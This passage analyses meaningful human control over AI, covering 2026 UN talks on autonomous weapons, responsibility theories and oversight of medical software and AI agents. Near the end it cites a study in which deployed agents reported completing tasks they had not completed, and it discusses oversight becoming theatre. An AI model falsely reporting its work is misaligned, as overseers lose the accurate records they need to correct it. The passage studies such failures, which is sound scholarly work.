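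The artillery drone is different because its mission lasts for hours. Norway pointed out that a decision before activation will not always be enough, since Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care to spare civilians, and attackers must reassess when circumstances change. Norway didn't infer a duty of constant direct control. But if the law requires a new judgement at some point, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon then. A commander with no link to the drone can't do that, so she should send it only on missions short and confined enough that no new judgement will be needed.

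The chair proposed that humans may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the weapon's use will comply with humanitarian law, based on the attack's anticipated effects. Pakistan objected that a state could make this determination in good faith and consider the requirement met, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Israel had the opposite concern, that the condition might require a human determination for every use. The United Nations transcript shows that the two sides disagreed much less about planning before an attack than about what humans must still be able to do once it begins.

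### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had suggested that it "stop the clock" on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch, the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. The delegations reversed the December formula to "control and human judgement". Israel and Japan had supported this change, Norway had been sceptical, and Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" could cover a machine that controls itself. Italy described the result as meaning that humans exercise control directly or indirectly, which makes the reading Pakistan feared less likely.

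The United Nations transcript of 4 September also records In den Bosch's understanding that the description of these weapons depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a drone that can select and attack targets by calling it a surveillance aircraft. Nor can users exclude a system by giving it a class of targets, such as "artillery". Choosing one particular formation that staff have already identified is a different case.

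Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also drops the December draft's ethical considerations and its references to design and development. Under the December draft, states were to take the prohibitions and control measures into account in the design, development and use of these weapons. Removing design and development particularly weakens control before an attack, because a commander can't add a recall function that the designers left out.

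Human Rights Watch also lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the cuts. The December draft didn't mention these four qualities. The July 2026 version did, as the ICRC's paper shows, but they were gone within two months. Their removal therefore only reversed an addition to the December draft, but the ICRC had considered them essential to the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

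It is less clear how far the group narrowed the applicable law. Human Rights Watch says the group narrowed it from all international law to humanitarian law alone. A week after the adoption, in den Bosch spoke of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which Norway had read as including human rights law where it applies in war. If that phrase is in the relevant paragraph, the group narrowed the law less than Human Rights Watch suggests.

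Negotiators seem to have dropped the rule on mission parameters on the last evening. That afternoon, Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph on such parameters, which it said allowed autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits a human had authorised. At the United Nations meeting the following week, France said the missing elements that needed more work included restrictions on changing these parameters, legal reviews of modified systems, the technical details of testing, and the practical side of accountability. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but the US delegation praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical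 advance.

### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of a treaty want it to do more than restate humanitarian law. The ICRC asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of violations. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are protected, but a sensor may not recognise a raised hand or an injury. Existing law forbids attacking such soldiers but leaves each army to judge whether its weapon can distinguish them from soldiers who are still fighting. A ban would no longer leave that judgement to the army.

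Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in a statement of 4 March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Austria wanted common rules to prevent a "myriad" of national interpretations. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots said in a joint statement that states should act before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

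Russia replies that humanitarian law already applies in full and that nobody has given convincing reasons for further bans or restrictions. It also expects autonomous weapons to offer large advantages that could reduce the harm they cause. Israel likewise considers existing law sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities. The United States wants experts to explain in more detail how existing rules apply and states to exchange information voluntarily about their practice. India also supports more discussion, because it fears that early rules could stigmatise the technology and obstruct legitimate research.

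These states are right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. If the artillery drone strikes a hospital, no new treaty is needed to ask whether the attack was unlawful. Existing law is less helpful before the launch, when someone has to decide how much testing is enough or how long the drone may fly without a human decision. The American directive settles part of this for American forces. Russia's position would leave other armies free to decide differently.

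Türkiye's statement on the last day shows a further weakness in relying on existing law. It said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law, and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC agrees with much of this, since it derives control over effects from existing rules and does not ask for constant control. But Türkiye also said that "must" in the text applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Türkiye hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, the source of the constant-care duty on which Norway relied, and it declined to acknowledge that the report's formulations reflect settled customary law. Existing law may therefore impose different duties on two armies using the same drone. Türkiye doesn't want the group's work to become the basis for a binding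 instrument, whereas the ICRC wants a treaty partly to make such duties specific.

### Two more years

Human Rights Watch reports that 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, supported negotiations on binding rules by September 2026. The 70 were a majority of the parties, but decisions require consensus. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations before the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

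The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. According to Anews, the group of experts will spend the next two years developing an instrument and will recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate" in the mandate. The previous mandate covered only "elements" of an instrument. The new one is a step forward, but it postpones the question that divided the states.

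Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and cited a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining differences. The United States had asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions and smaller groups for technical questions. The result is closer to the US position, although an instrument with detailed technical annexes could still be useful if armies adopted it as policy.

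### Remaining risk and misuse

The December draft bans the use of an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. This rule tests predictability and does little to define how much harm is acceptable. A drone known to hit the wrong object twice in every 100 strikes might pass, because its commander can plan for that error rate. But if nobody has tested a drone in fog, using it in fog should fail the test, even if it would have performed perfectly. Singapore pointed out that the legal standard is based on expected effects and doesn't require perfect prediction.

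Passing this test doesn't settle whether the two wrong strikes are acceptable. The commander must still take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, so the same error rate might be tolerable in an empty desert and unlawful beside a village. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to judge remaining risk before it sells a product. For weapons, the commander must repeat part of that judgement for every attack, because the military advantage and the number of civilians nearby aren't known when the weapon is made.

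Legal reviews are supposed to catch unsuitable weapons earlier. Under the December draft, states should review whether international law would prohibit a weapon in some or all circumstances, and repeat the review after modifications that significantly affect its targeting or expected effects. Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that Additional Protocol I already obliges its parties to review new weapons. For software, the repeat review is more important than the first, because if an update teaches the artillery drone to recognise lorries, a commander can infer little about the new version from the approval of the old one. The US delegation listed the timing and method of such reviews among the issues for which the group had run out of time.

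Under the draft, states should also prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft does not suggest how. No operator approves each of the artillery drone's targets, so the bias would affect earlier or later decisions instead. For example, a commander might too readily accept the search area that planning software suggests, or a supervisor might see an odd flight path and assume the drone is working properly. Understandable displays and training in the weapon's limitations, which the draft recommends elsewhere, could help with both, but the draft does not require anyone to measure whether they do.

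It covers misuse even less fully. Testing and training should ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations are understood "in their expected use", but there is no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse. Yet the ICRC sees a real risk that states and armed groups will acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, as they have other weapons, and that criminals or terrorists will obtain them. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the November conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

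The December draft had one paragraph relevant to this danger. Under it, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September 2026. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the text to address the transfer and diversion of such weapons.

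Even that paragraph would not have covered the artillery drone, which a trained army can use lawfully. An army could follow all five control measures and then lose the drone to an armed group that switches off the area limit and changes the target list. A design that ties these settings to an authorised user would make such changes harder, but the final report no longer refers to design.

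## Philosophical accounts of meaningful human control

Laws and draft treaties list measures such as a stop button, a trained reviewer or a limit on how long a weapon may operate, but they rarely explain why those measures would amount to control. Philosophers have tried to explain why, and many start from responsibility. On this view, a person has meaningful control of a system if others could fairly hold her responsible for what it does.

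### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", in which a harm occurs but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. People normally blame someone only if she had some control over what happened and knew, or could have known, what she was doing. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave and explain this in the manual, and the user is then responsible for how she uses it. A machine that learns from data may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted.

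Suppose the X-ray system leaves a collapsed lung unmarked and the patient dies while he waits. No engineer wrote the rule that put his image at the bottom of the list, because the software derived its own rules from thousands of earlier images. The radiologist had not opened the image yet, and the head of radiology had bought a product that had passed its tests. All of them contributed to the death, but each has an excuse.

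Naming someone in advance closes only part of this gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms of legal liability require only a causal contribution, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A rule that made the radiologist criminally responsible for images she had no time to open would be unfair and probably hard to enforce.

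The gap is also narrower than it seems from the story. The company sold the software knowing that it misses about three urgent images in every hundred. It could therefore predict that some patients would wait too long, although it could not have predicted this patient's death.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about responsibility for everyday actions. In this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so the process behind their decision doesn't respond to reasons well enough. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but the process behind their action isn't their own.

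Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory by counting machines as part of the process. On their account, the radiologist, the software and the hospital's worklist rules form one decision-making system. Their first condition for meaningful human control, "tracking", requires such a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances.

They take the test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain interrupts the Wimbledon final and the BBC shows last year's final, which Federer won. A viewer thinks he is watching this year's match and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Federer then wins this year's final as well. The viewer is right by luck, since he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Software can be right by luck too. In one of their examples, a program can tell wolves from huskies because most of the wolves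 in its photographs stood in snow. If it were given a husky in the snow, it would label it a wolf.

The X-ray software could take a more dangerous shortcut. Suppose it was trained on images of patients already being treated for a collapsed lung, many of whom had a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air escape. The software might then score well in tests by detecting the tube. In the hospital, it would flag patients whom doctors were already treating and miss undiagnosed ones. The hospital sorts images to reach undiagnosed patients sooner, so the software would not track the hospital's reason for using it.

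The tracking condition doesn't require perfection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept software that works with probabilities, and say people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for a particular purpose. A product that misses three urgent images in every hundred could therefore meet the condition, although they offer no method for choosing the threshold.

They also leave open whose reasons count. The reasons must be human, but could be a designer's, a legislator's or a user's. Tracking is therefore not value-neutral, as Liu and Xu also note. Two people can agree on everything the X-ray software does and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control, because one thinks it should follow the hospital's priorities and the other the patients'.

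In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the condition for cars that can switch between human and automated driving. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), they distinguish reasons close to an action, such as the need to brake now, from more distant ones, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow the driver's plan. Similarly, the X-ray software might rate each image defensibly but, over a month, keep one ward's patients waiting longer than the hospital would have agreed to.

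### Tracing

The second condition, "tracing", requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. The idea comes from cases in which someone lacks control when the harm occurs but is responsible for having lost it. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged him, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

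With complex machines, the chain of responsibility involves more people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. The pilot should check before the flight, or have others check for him, that the equipment will let him do what he ought to. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for an accident he could no longer prevent in the air. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers therefore have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible.

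The radiologist has a similar duty to ask whether the company tested its software on patients like hers. If the company refuses to tell her, she has a good excuse and the company doesn't.

*Meaningful human control*, the 2021 paper by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, restates the condition as requiring at least one relevant person to have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system. This is harder to meet than it seems because, read literally, it requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. An engineer who understands the software and a radiologist who understands how a delay affects a patient would not together meet the condition if neither understood both.

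A system can meet either condition without the other. Suppose the hospital receives the sorting function in a routine software update, and the firm that developed it has since closed. The function responds to the right features in every kind of patient, so it tracks the relevant reasons. But tracing fails, because nobody at the supplier understands the function's limits and the radiologists don't know that it is reordering their list. If an image is then missed, there is a responsibility gap.

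Suppose the chief engineer of the X-ray company discovers the shortcut with the chest drains, understands that undiagnosed patients will wait longer, and sells the product unchanged. Tracing succeeds because the engineer clearly understood the danger and is responsible. But tracking fails and the patients are worse off than in the first hospital, so being able to blame someone is a poor substitute for a system that responds to the right things.

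### Four properties that engineers can build towards

Neither condition tells an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore propose four properties of a system made up of people and AI:

- It has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which describes the situations in which the system can operate and those in which it ought to, and the AI stays within it.
- The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, its context, and each other's abilities and limits.
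- The people have enough ability and authority over the system to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property extends the car-engineering term "operational design domain", which covers conditions such as road type and weather, to a "moral" operational design domain. The word "moral" distinguishes what a system ought to do from what it can do, just as a hammer ought to drive nails but can also injure people. Under the fourth property, a person who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and an investigator should later be able to find the decisions behind an outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition. The fourth property requires companies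 and hospitals to log the relevant decisions.

The third property is the most useful in the radiologist's case. A person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. With ten seconds per image, she has the responsibility and the authority but not the ability to find a small collapsed lung. The hospital could correct the imbalance by giving her more time or by accepting responsibility for errors she could not have found. Either change would be fairer to her, but only giving her more time would help patients.

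Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for meaningful human control but not sufficient. Each property comes in degrees, and a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. They do not specify how much of each is enough, which they expect to depend on the context.

### Levels of control

Other authors grade control by what the person does. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey distinguishes five levels for weapons. At the first and highest level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, she chooses from a list of targets that the software suggests. At the third, the software selects a target and she must approve it. At the fourth, she has only a limited time to veto the software's selection. At the fifth, the software selects and attacks without her. Sharkey accepts the second level only if the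 person really deliberates about each choice. He rejects the third because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini reject a single level of human control for all weapons. They would require a high level by default and allow less for uses that states have agreed on, such as defence against incoming munitions. This fits Singapore's argument in Geneva about missiles that arrive within seconds.

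Such a scale is much easier to apply than tracking. An inspector can see whether a system waits for approval but would need many tests to find out which features of an image it responds to. However, she can infer little about the quality of control from the level unless, as Sharkey insists, the person also has the information and time to deliberate. One product can also have two levels, as the X-ray system does for the worklist and the diagnosis.

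### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the person overseeing the system and treats "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. It takes the main objective of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives the four conditions that the European Data Protection Supervisor's staff later adopted.

*Causal power* means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button doesn't work or if her organisation ignores her corrections by default. *Epistemic access* means she knows enough about her situation, including which action would reduce the risk. *Self-control* means she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out. Sleep deprivation can remove it, as can a job so dull that a normal person's attention drifts. *Fitting intentions*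 mean she wants to reduce risk while giving suitable weight to others' interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might meet the other three conditions and use his position to reject applicants of colour.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If this is right, a hospital that gives its radiologist too little time to notice an error loses both a safeguard and its grounds for blaming her. But a morally responsible person isn't always an effective overseer, since the racist admissions officer is fully responsible and makes the system worse.

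Like the four design properties, effectiveness is a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues call how much is needed in a given context an open and important question, and they don't try to answer it. They defend vague words such as "sufficient" by arguing that a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. That is reasonable for a definition, but a hospital couldn't use the definition to decide whether 20 seconds per image is enough.

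### Control for what?

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) argues that these debates commonly leave out the purpose of control. People value control as a way to secure safety, dignity and responsibility, among other things, and each purpose may call for a different institutional design. On weapons, Davidovic (2025) adds in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that humans can exert control in various ways and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of them.

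The hospital would organise its work differently for each purpose. For safety, it might have a radiologist spend two minutes on each borderline image and none on the clearest ones, if tests showed that this caught the most collapsed lungs. For responsibility, it would need someone who understood this arrangement and had the power to change it, though she might never look at an individual image. For dignity, it might need a doctor to look at each image and discuss it with the patient, even if this did not reduce errors. A single rule such as "a radiologist must review every image" could serve all three purposes moderately well, but it would not be the best rule for any of them.

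In *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, Robbins further complicates the problem by asking which humans need control and over what, which might be the training data, the inputs or the outputs. The company controls the training data and the radiologist controls the report, so the claim that "humans control the system" could be true of one and false of the other.

Defenders of tracking can reply, in part, that safety, fairness and respect for patients are all moral reasons, and that a system can respond to all of them. If a patient objects to having software rank his image, the hospital could let him opt out, and the system would then respond to his reason too. The tracing condition covers responsibility. The account therefore allows for several purposes, and people who disagree about them can at least say which reasons they think the system ignores.

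This answer works less well against the objection from dignity. Someone who believes that only a human may decide about a person's life objects to who makes the decision, so making the machine respond better to reasons would not meet the objection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention this objection but build on a theory in which handing a decision to a machine does not in itself remove human responsibility. They can reject the objection, but tracking doesn't show that it is wrong.

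Baum and colleagues also discuss a problem about responsibility, which they attribute to the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp. He argues that a system should track the reasons people actually have, whether or not these reasons motivate them. But some reasons apply to everyone. Anybody has reason to want a collapsed lung found quickly, so the fact that the software responds to this reason doesn't identify who controls it or who should answer for it. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons can belong to a person's role, as a radiologist's duty to her patients does. The reply is convincing where someone clearly occupies such a role. Davidovic's point still holds, however, because neither tracking nor roles determine how much control is enough, and a hospital has to settle that by deciding what it wants the control to achieve.

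### Limits on use and what a person could have known

None of these accounts contains a duty as specific as the AI Act's requirement to evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse. The closest equivalent is the moral operational design domain. For the X-ray system, it would exclude use on children, on whom the company never tested the software. It would also exclude sending a patient home because his image is unmarked, even though the software can technically be used that way. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the AI to include measures that keep it within its limits. They cite geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a set area, and aircraft controls that stop a pilot from leaving the safe range of flight. They accept that moral limits are much harder to enforce and will remain blurred, so people must also be able to decide when not to use a system.

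They also recognise that people change their behaviour once they have an aid, as when a driver with steering assistance starts to speed. They suggest that the system could then move to a safe fallback state or draw the driver's attention back to the road. A rough equivalent would be a worklist that stopped accepting new images until someone had read the old unmarked ones, though an emergency department could hardly tolerate that.

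Tracing helps decide who is responsible when such limits fail. If the radiologist knows that the software misses three urgent images in every hundred and stops reading the unmarked ones, her responsibility for a later death traces back to that decision. If the company told her it misses none, responsibility shifts towards the company. A manager who sets a schedule that nobody can meet without skipping images is in a similar position to the drunk driver, because he could have known that some patient would suffer, even though he may not know which one.

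Sterz and colleagues treat misuse by the overseer mainly as a failure of intentions, and they identify working conditions that make it more likely. An employer can foresee that a recruiter who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfair rankings may neglect the second task if the two conflict, and that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand.

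Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues agree that such control does not prevent people from knowingly operating a system unethically. If a hospital manager orders the discharge of everyone with an unmarked image, better control over the software may only help him do it. Stopping this kind of deliberate misuse requires other safeguards, such as the law or a colleague who refuses the order.

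### Harm under full control

Harm can occur even if a system meets every condition in these accounts. Tracking permits some errors, and Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to have sufficient, but not complete, knowledge. Suppose the company has disclosed the error rate of three in a hundred, the hospital has accepted it for good reasons, and a rested radiologist with a minute for each image overlooks a very small collapsed lung. The patient is harmed even though nobody was careless.

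Tracing leads to the people who understood the error rate and chose to accept it. They are responsible for that choice, but if it was reasonable, they don't deserve blame for the result. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, the radiologist is responsible for missing the almost invisible sign only if she had sufficient knowledge of the situation, and it is debatable whether the sign gave her that knowledge.

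Baum and colleagues offer a further answer, based on earlier work by one of them, Maximilian Kiener. They distinguish being answerable from deserving blame. An answerable person owes those affected an account of her conduct. She can justify it, or admit that something was wrong and offer an excuse, and she deserves blame only if she can do neither. They call this answerability "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault.

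The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. Baum and colleagues apply this reply to people who deploy AI agents, and it would also fit the head of radiology. She could not have prevented this miss, but her role obliged her to guard against missed images, so she owes the patient's family an explanation.

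This is an attractive way to deal with the responsibility gap because it gives the family someone to question without blaming anyone who isn't at fault. But it doesn't help with a type of harm that nobody's role covers, and, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't determine who pays compensation. An explanation after the fact also doesn't reduce the risk. Baum and colleagues prefer to speak of closing a "control gap", by which they mean building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable, rather than finding someone to blame.

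### Overseeing AI agents in advance

Baum and colleagues developed their argument for AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking many actions on their own. Their example is an agent that manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 an hour for eight hours, reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take the professor two hours and 40 minutes, and she might as well answer many of them herself.

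Reviewing each action would also miss some of the harm. Suppose the agent declines a student's request for supervision because the slot is already taken. Each such decision is reasonable, but students tend to ask at short notice, so they lose out to journalists and collaborators week after week. The professor would never have agreed to that pattern. If she looks only at monthly totals, she finds out after the students have gone without supervision. Baum and colleagues conclude that "reactive" oversight, which responds to what the agent does, is not enough here and needs an "anticipatory" complement.

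Before the agent starts, the professor writes a "normative agenda". It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the wider considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She might write that supervision takes priority over interviews, that unpublished manuscripts never leave the group, and that the agent must ask before it declines the same student twice. She then inspects records of its actions, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. The agent's behaviour must change when the agenda changes, which is the tracking condition applied to her longer-term reasons.

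The agenda needs technical support. Training can make the agent more responsive to it, and limits built into the agent or its surroundings can block forbidden actions whatever the agent is inclined to do. A ban on sending manuscripts is much stronger if the agent has no access to the folder. Baum and colleagues require that the professor be able to state her reasons in a form that allows exceptions, compare the agent's record with them, and have her revisions take effect promptly.

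Under this approach, the professor's control has to be effective when she sets and revises the agenda. She approves single actions only in cases that the agenda identifies in advance. The commander of the artillery drone also exercises much of her control before the launch, but the professor can revise her instructions continually. A regulator should therefore ask for a series of revised agendas, each responding to a problem the professor had found, because it would be much better evidence of her control than a log of approvals. Baum and colleagues argue that the approach is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, but leave open whether a deployer's agenda could amount to a substantial modification and so make the deployer a provider.

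The proposal also spreads responsibility between the professor and the agent's provider. If the professor wrote a careless agenda or never inspected the records, she is at fault. If she did both properly and the agent ignored her instructions, the provider is answerable. Both may be fully answerable for the same harm, which Baum and colleagues call an abundance of responsibility and consider easier to manage than a responsibility gap. They may be too optimistic, since two parties who each owe an explanation can blame each other.

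Baum and colleagues admit that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can become "oversight theatre", much like a loan officer's signature on every refusal. Their requirements make such a pretence easier to detect but don't prevent it. Reading an agent's logs is also demanding, and a professor who bought the agent to save time may not want to do it. Their account of responsibility covers one person who supervises one or more agents, but not agents that negotiate with each other, several people who share the supervision, or an institution that acts as the supervisor. The last gap matters because a hospital would normally be such an institution.

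Inspection also depends on accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues that tested deployed agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. In some cases, agents reported completing tasks they had not completed. A supervisor who relied on those reports would revise her agenda based on false information, so she needs records that the agent doesn't write itself. According to Baum and colleagues, current systems do not appear to meet their requirements in any demanding sense. They argue that if high-risk agents must meet these requirements to be overseen effectively, organisations should postpone using them until they do.

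## Meaningful human control in medicine: Braun et al. (2020) and the work that followed

The purpose of control is more settled in medicine than Davidovic found it to be elsewhere, because doctors already have a duty to act for the good of their patients. But patients also have a say in their treatment, so medical ethicists have to decide how much control belongs to the doctor and how much to the patient. Braun and colleagues gave an early answer in 2020 that several later papers build on or criticise.

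Braun, Hummel, Beck and Dabrock (2020) wrote about decision support systems, software that takes data about a patient and gives a diagnosis, prediction or recommendation. They argue that this software changes how doctors and patients deal with each other and with machines, and that these changes affect what principles such as autonomy and justice require. Many ethicists instead start from a list of such principles and apply it to the software.

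### Three kinds of decision support

The 2020 article takes its three categories of system from Yu, Beam and Kohane's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2018), a review that models how information flows in each. A conventional system receives a patient's data and gives the clinician a statement to consider. An integrative system requests and collects data itself, presents the result to the clinician and writes it into the patient's record. A fully automated system reaches a decision and updates the record without a clinician taking part.

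Suppose a woman with diabetes needs a new insulin dose. With a conventional system, her doctor enters the blood results and reads the suggested dose. With an integrative system, the software has already collected a week of readings from her glucose sensor, and the doctor finds the suggested dose in her record when the appointment begins. A fully automated system changes the dose overnight.

The doctor's relationship with the machine changes first, because a suggestion already in the record shapes what she expects before she examines the patient. Doctor and patient then have another piece of evidence to assess together, which may conflict with what they had planned. The patient also has her own relationship with the machine, since she supplies data that may help to train it and it may remind her to take her medicine. This could give her a larger part in her own care, but it could also make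 her more vulnerable if she doesn't know how the software arrived at its advice or whether its training data included people like her.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, treat the three categories as levels of meaningful human control. But the categories don't reliably measure control, since a doctor who checks every sensor reading in an integrative system may have more of it than one who copies a conventional system's dose without thinking. The hospital's X-ray software doesn't fit neatly into any category, since it gives the radiologist marks to consider but reorders her worklist by itself.

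Kempt and colleagues set aside full automation as too speculative. That was already debatable in 2022, because a 2018 trial had tested an autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in primary care (cited in Yu, Beam and Kohane's review).

### Four notions under strain

Braun and colleagues examine how these changes affect trustworthiness, transparency, agency and responsibility. Clinicians and patients have different grounds for trusting a system. Clinicians want software that is easy to use and whose risks and benefits have been adequately analysed. Patients want better care, preferably with a clinician still involved who can compare the output with her own judgement. Braun and colleagues don't propose acceptable levels of risk, but they want the law to clarify them in advance, so that hospitals know their legal position and injured patients can show that someone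 exceeded the limit.

Transparency is difficult because software can be opaque in two ways. People may not know how it calculated a result, or why the result should be true. Suppose a system recommends admitting a woman with chest pain. An engineer might show which of 200 measurements raised her score without anyone knowing whether those measurements have anything to do with her heart. Opacity makes it harder to assess risks beforehand and to prove afterwards whose error caused the damage.

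The doctor also shares her agency with the people who collected the data and developed the model, which can leave a responsibility gap if the patient comes to harm. Braun et al. (2020) are unconvinced by the common reply that the doctor is responsible because she made the final decision. The software is useful partly because it finds correlations she can't see, so she is badly placed to check them. On this view, either doctors give up powerful tools that they can't fully check, or lawyers and ethicists have to rethink how they assign responsibility. The choice is perhaps less stark, since a doctor can often test a conclusion without retracing the calculation, for instance by ordering a scan.

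Solving only one of these problems may not help much. If the doctor only partly understands the software, the patient usually understands it even less, so his consent is less informed. Making the doctor legally responsible lets the patient sue but doesn't give him any information about the recommendation.

### What humans must decide

The basic requirement in Braun et al. (2020) is that humans keep authority over decisions and AI remains an auxiliary tool. Important clinical choices, such as how to treat a patient, allocate resources or weigh risks, require human "supervision, reflexion and approval". This is stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act, which doesn't generally require approval of each output. It seems to rule out letting an AI change an insulin dose overnight, unless it is enough for a human to approve a range of doses in advance.

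The article has no test for which choices are important. Sorting the X-ray worklist allocates a scarce resource, the radiologist's time, so it may need her approval. But if she had to approve every change in the order, she might as well sort the images herself. The hospital could sensibly have her approve the sorting rule instead, but that would give her much less control over what happens to any one patient.

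The authors propose three lines of work to put the requirement into practice. The first is legal. They list several options, including strict liability (liability without fault), compulsory insurance, an accountable human in the loop, and even legal personality for AI systems. They don't choose between these, and would judge each by whether it promotes human control. They want both algorithms and developers to be certified, and suggest that regulators could require evidence that a system reliably improves patient outcomes. This is a demanding standard, because software can detect more collapsed lungs without helping any patient recover sooner.

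The second concerns data. Braun and colleagues want patients to become "comanagers" of their data. They consider it inadequate to limit only what organisations collect, since much depends on what organisations infer. They therefore discuss Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal for a right to reasonable inferences, which would require an organisation to explain why its data justify a high-risk conclusion about someone and whether that conclusion is accurate. People would still have to settle what "reasonable" means in each context. Such rights could let a patient decide whether the X-ray company may train its software on his image, but they give him little influence over what his doctor does with the result.

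The third line of work, the clinician's own authority, contains the article's treatment of remaining risk.

### The risk that remains

As people come to expect more from these systems, the burden of proof may shift to a doctor who declines to use one or contradicts its output. Braun and colleagues argue that whether this undermines meaningful human control depends on two conditions. There must be sound evidence that, in the particular context, relying on the system serves the patient's needs better than the alternatives. Humans, in particular the clinician and patient together, must then deliberate on any remaining risks and uncertainties.

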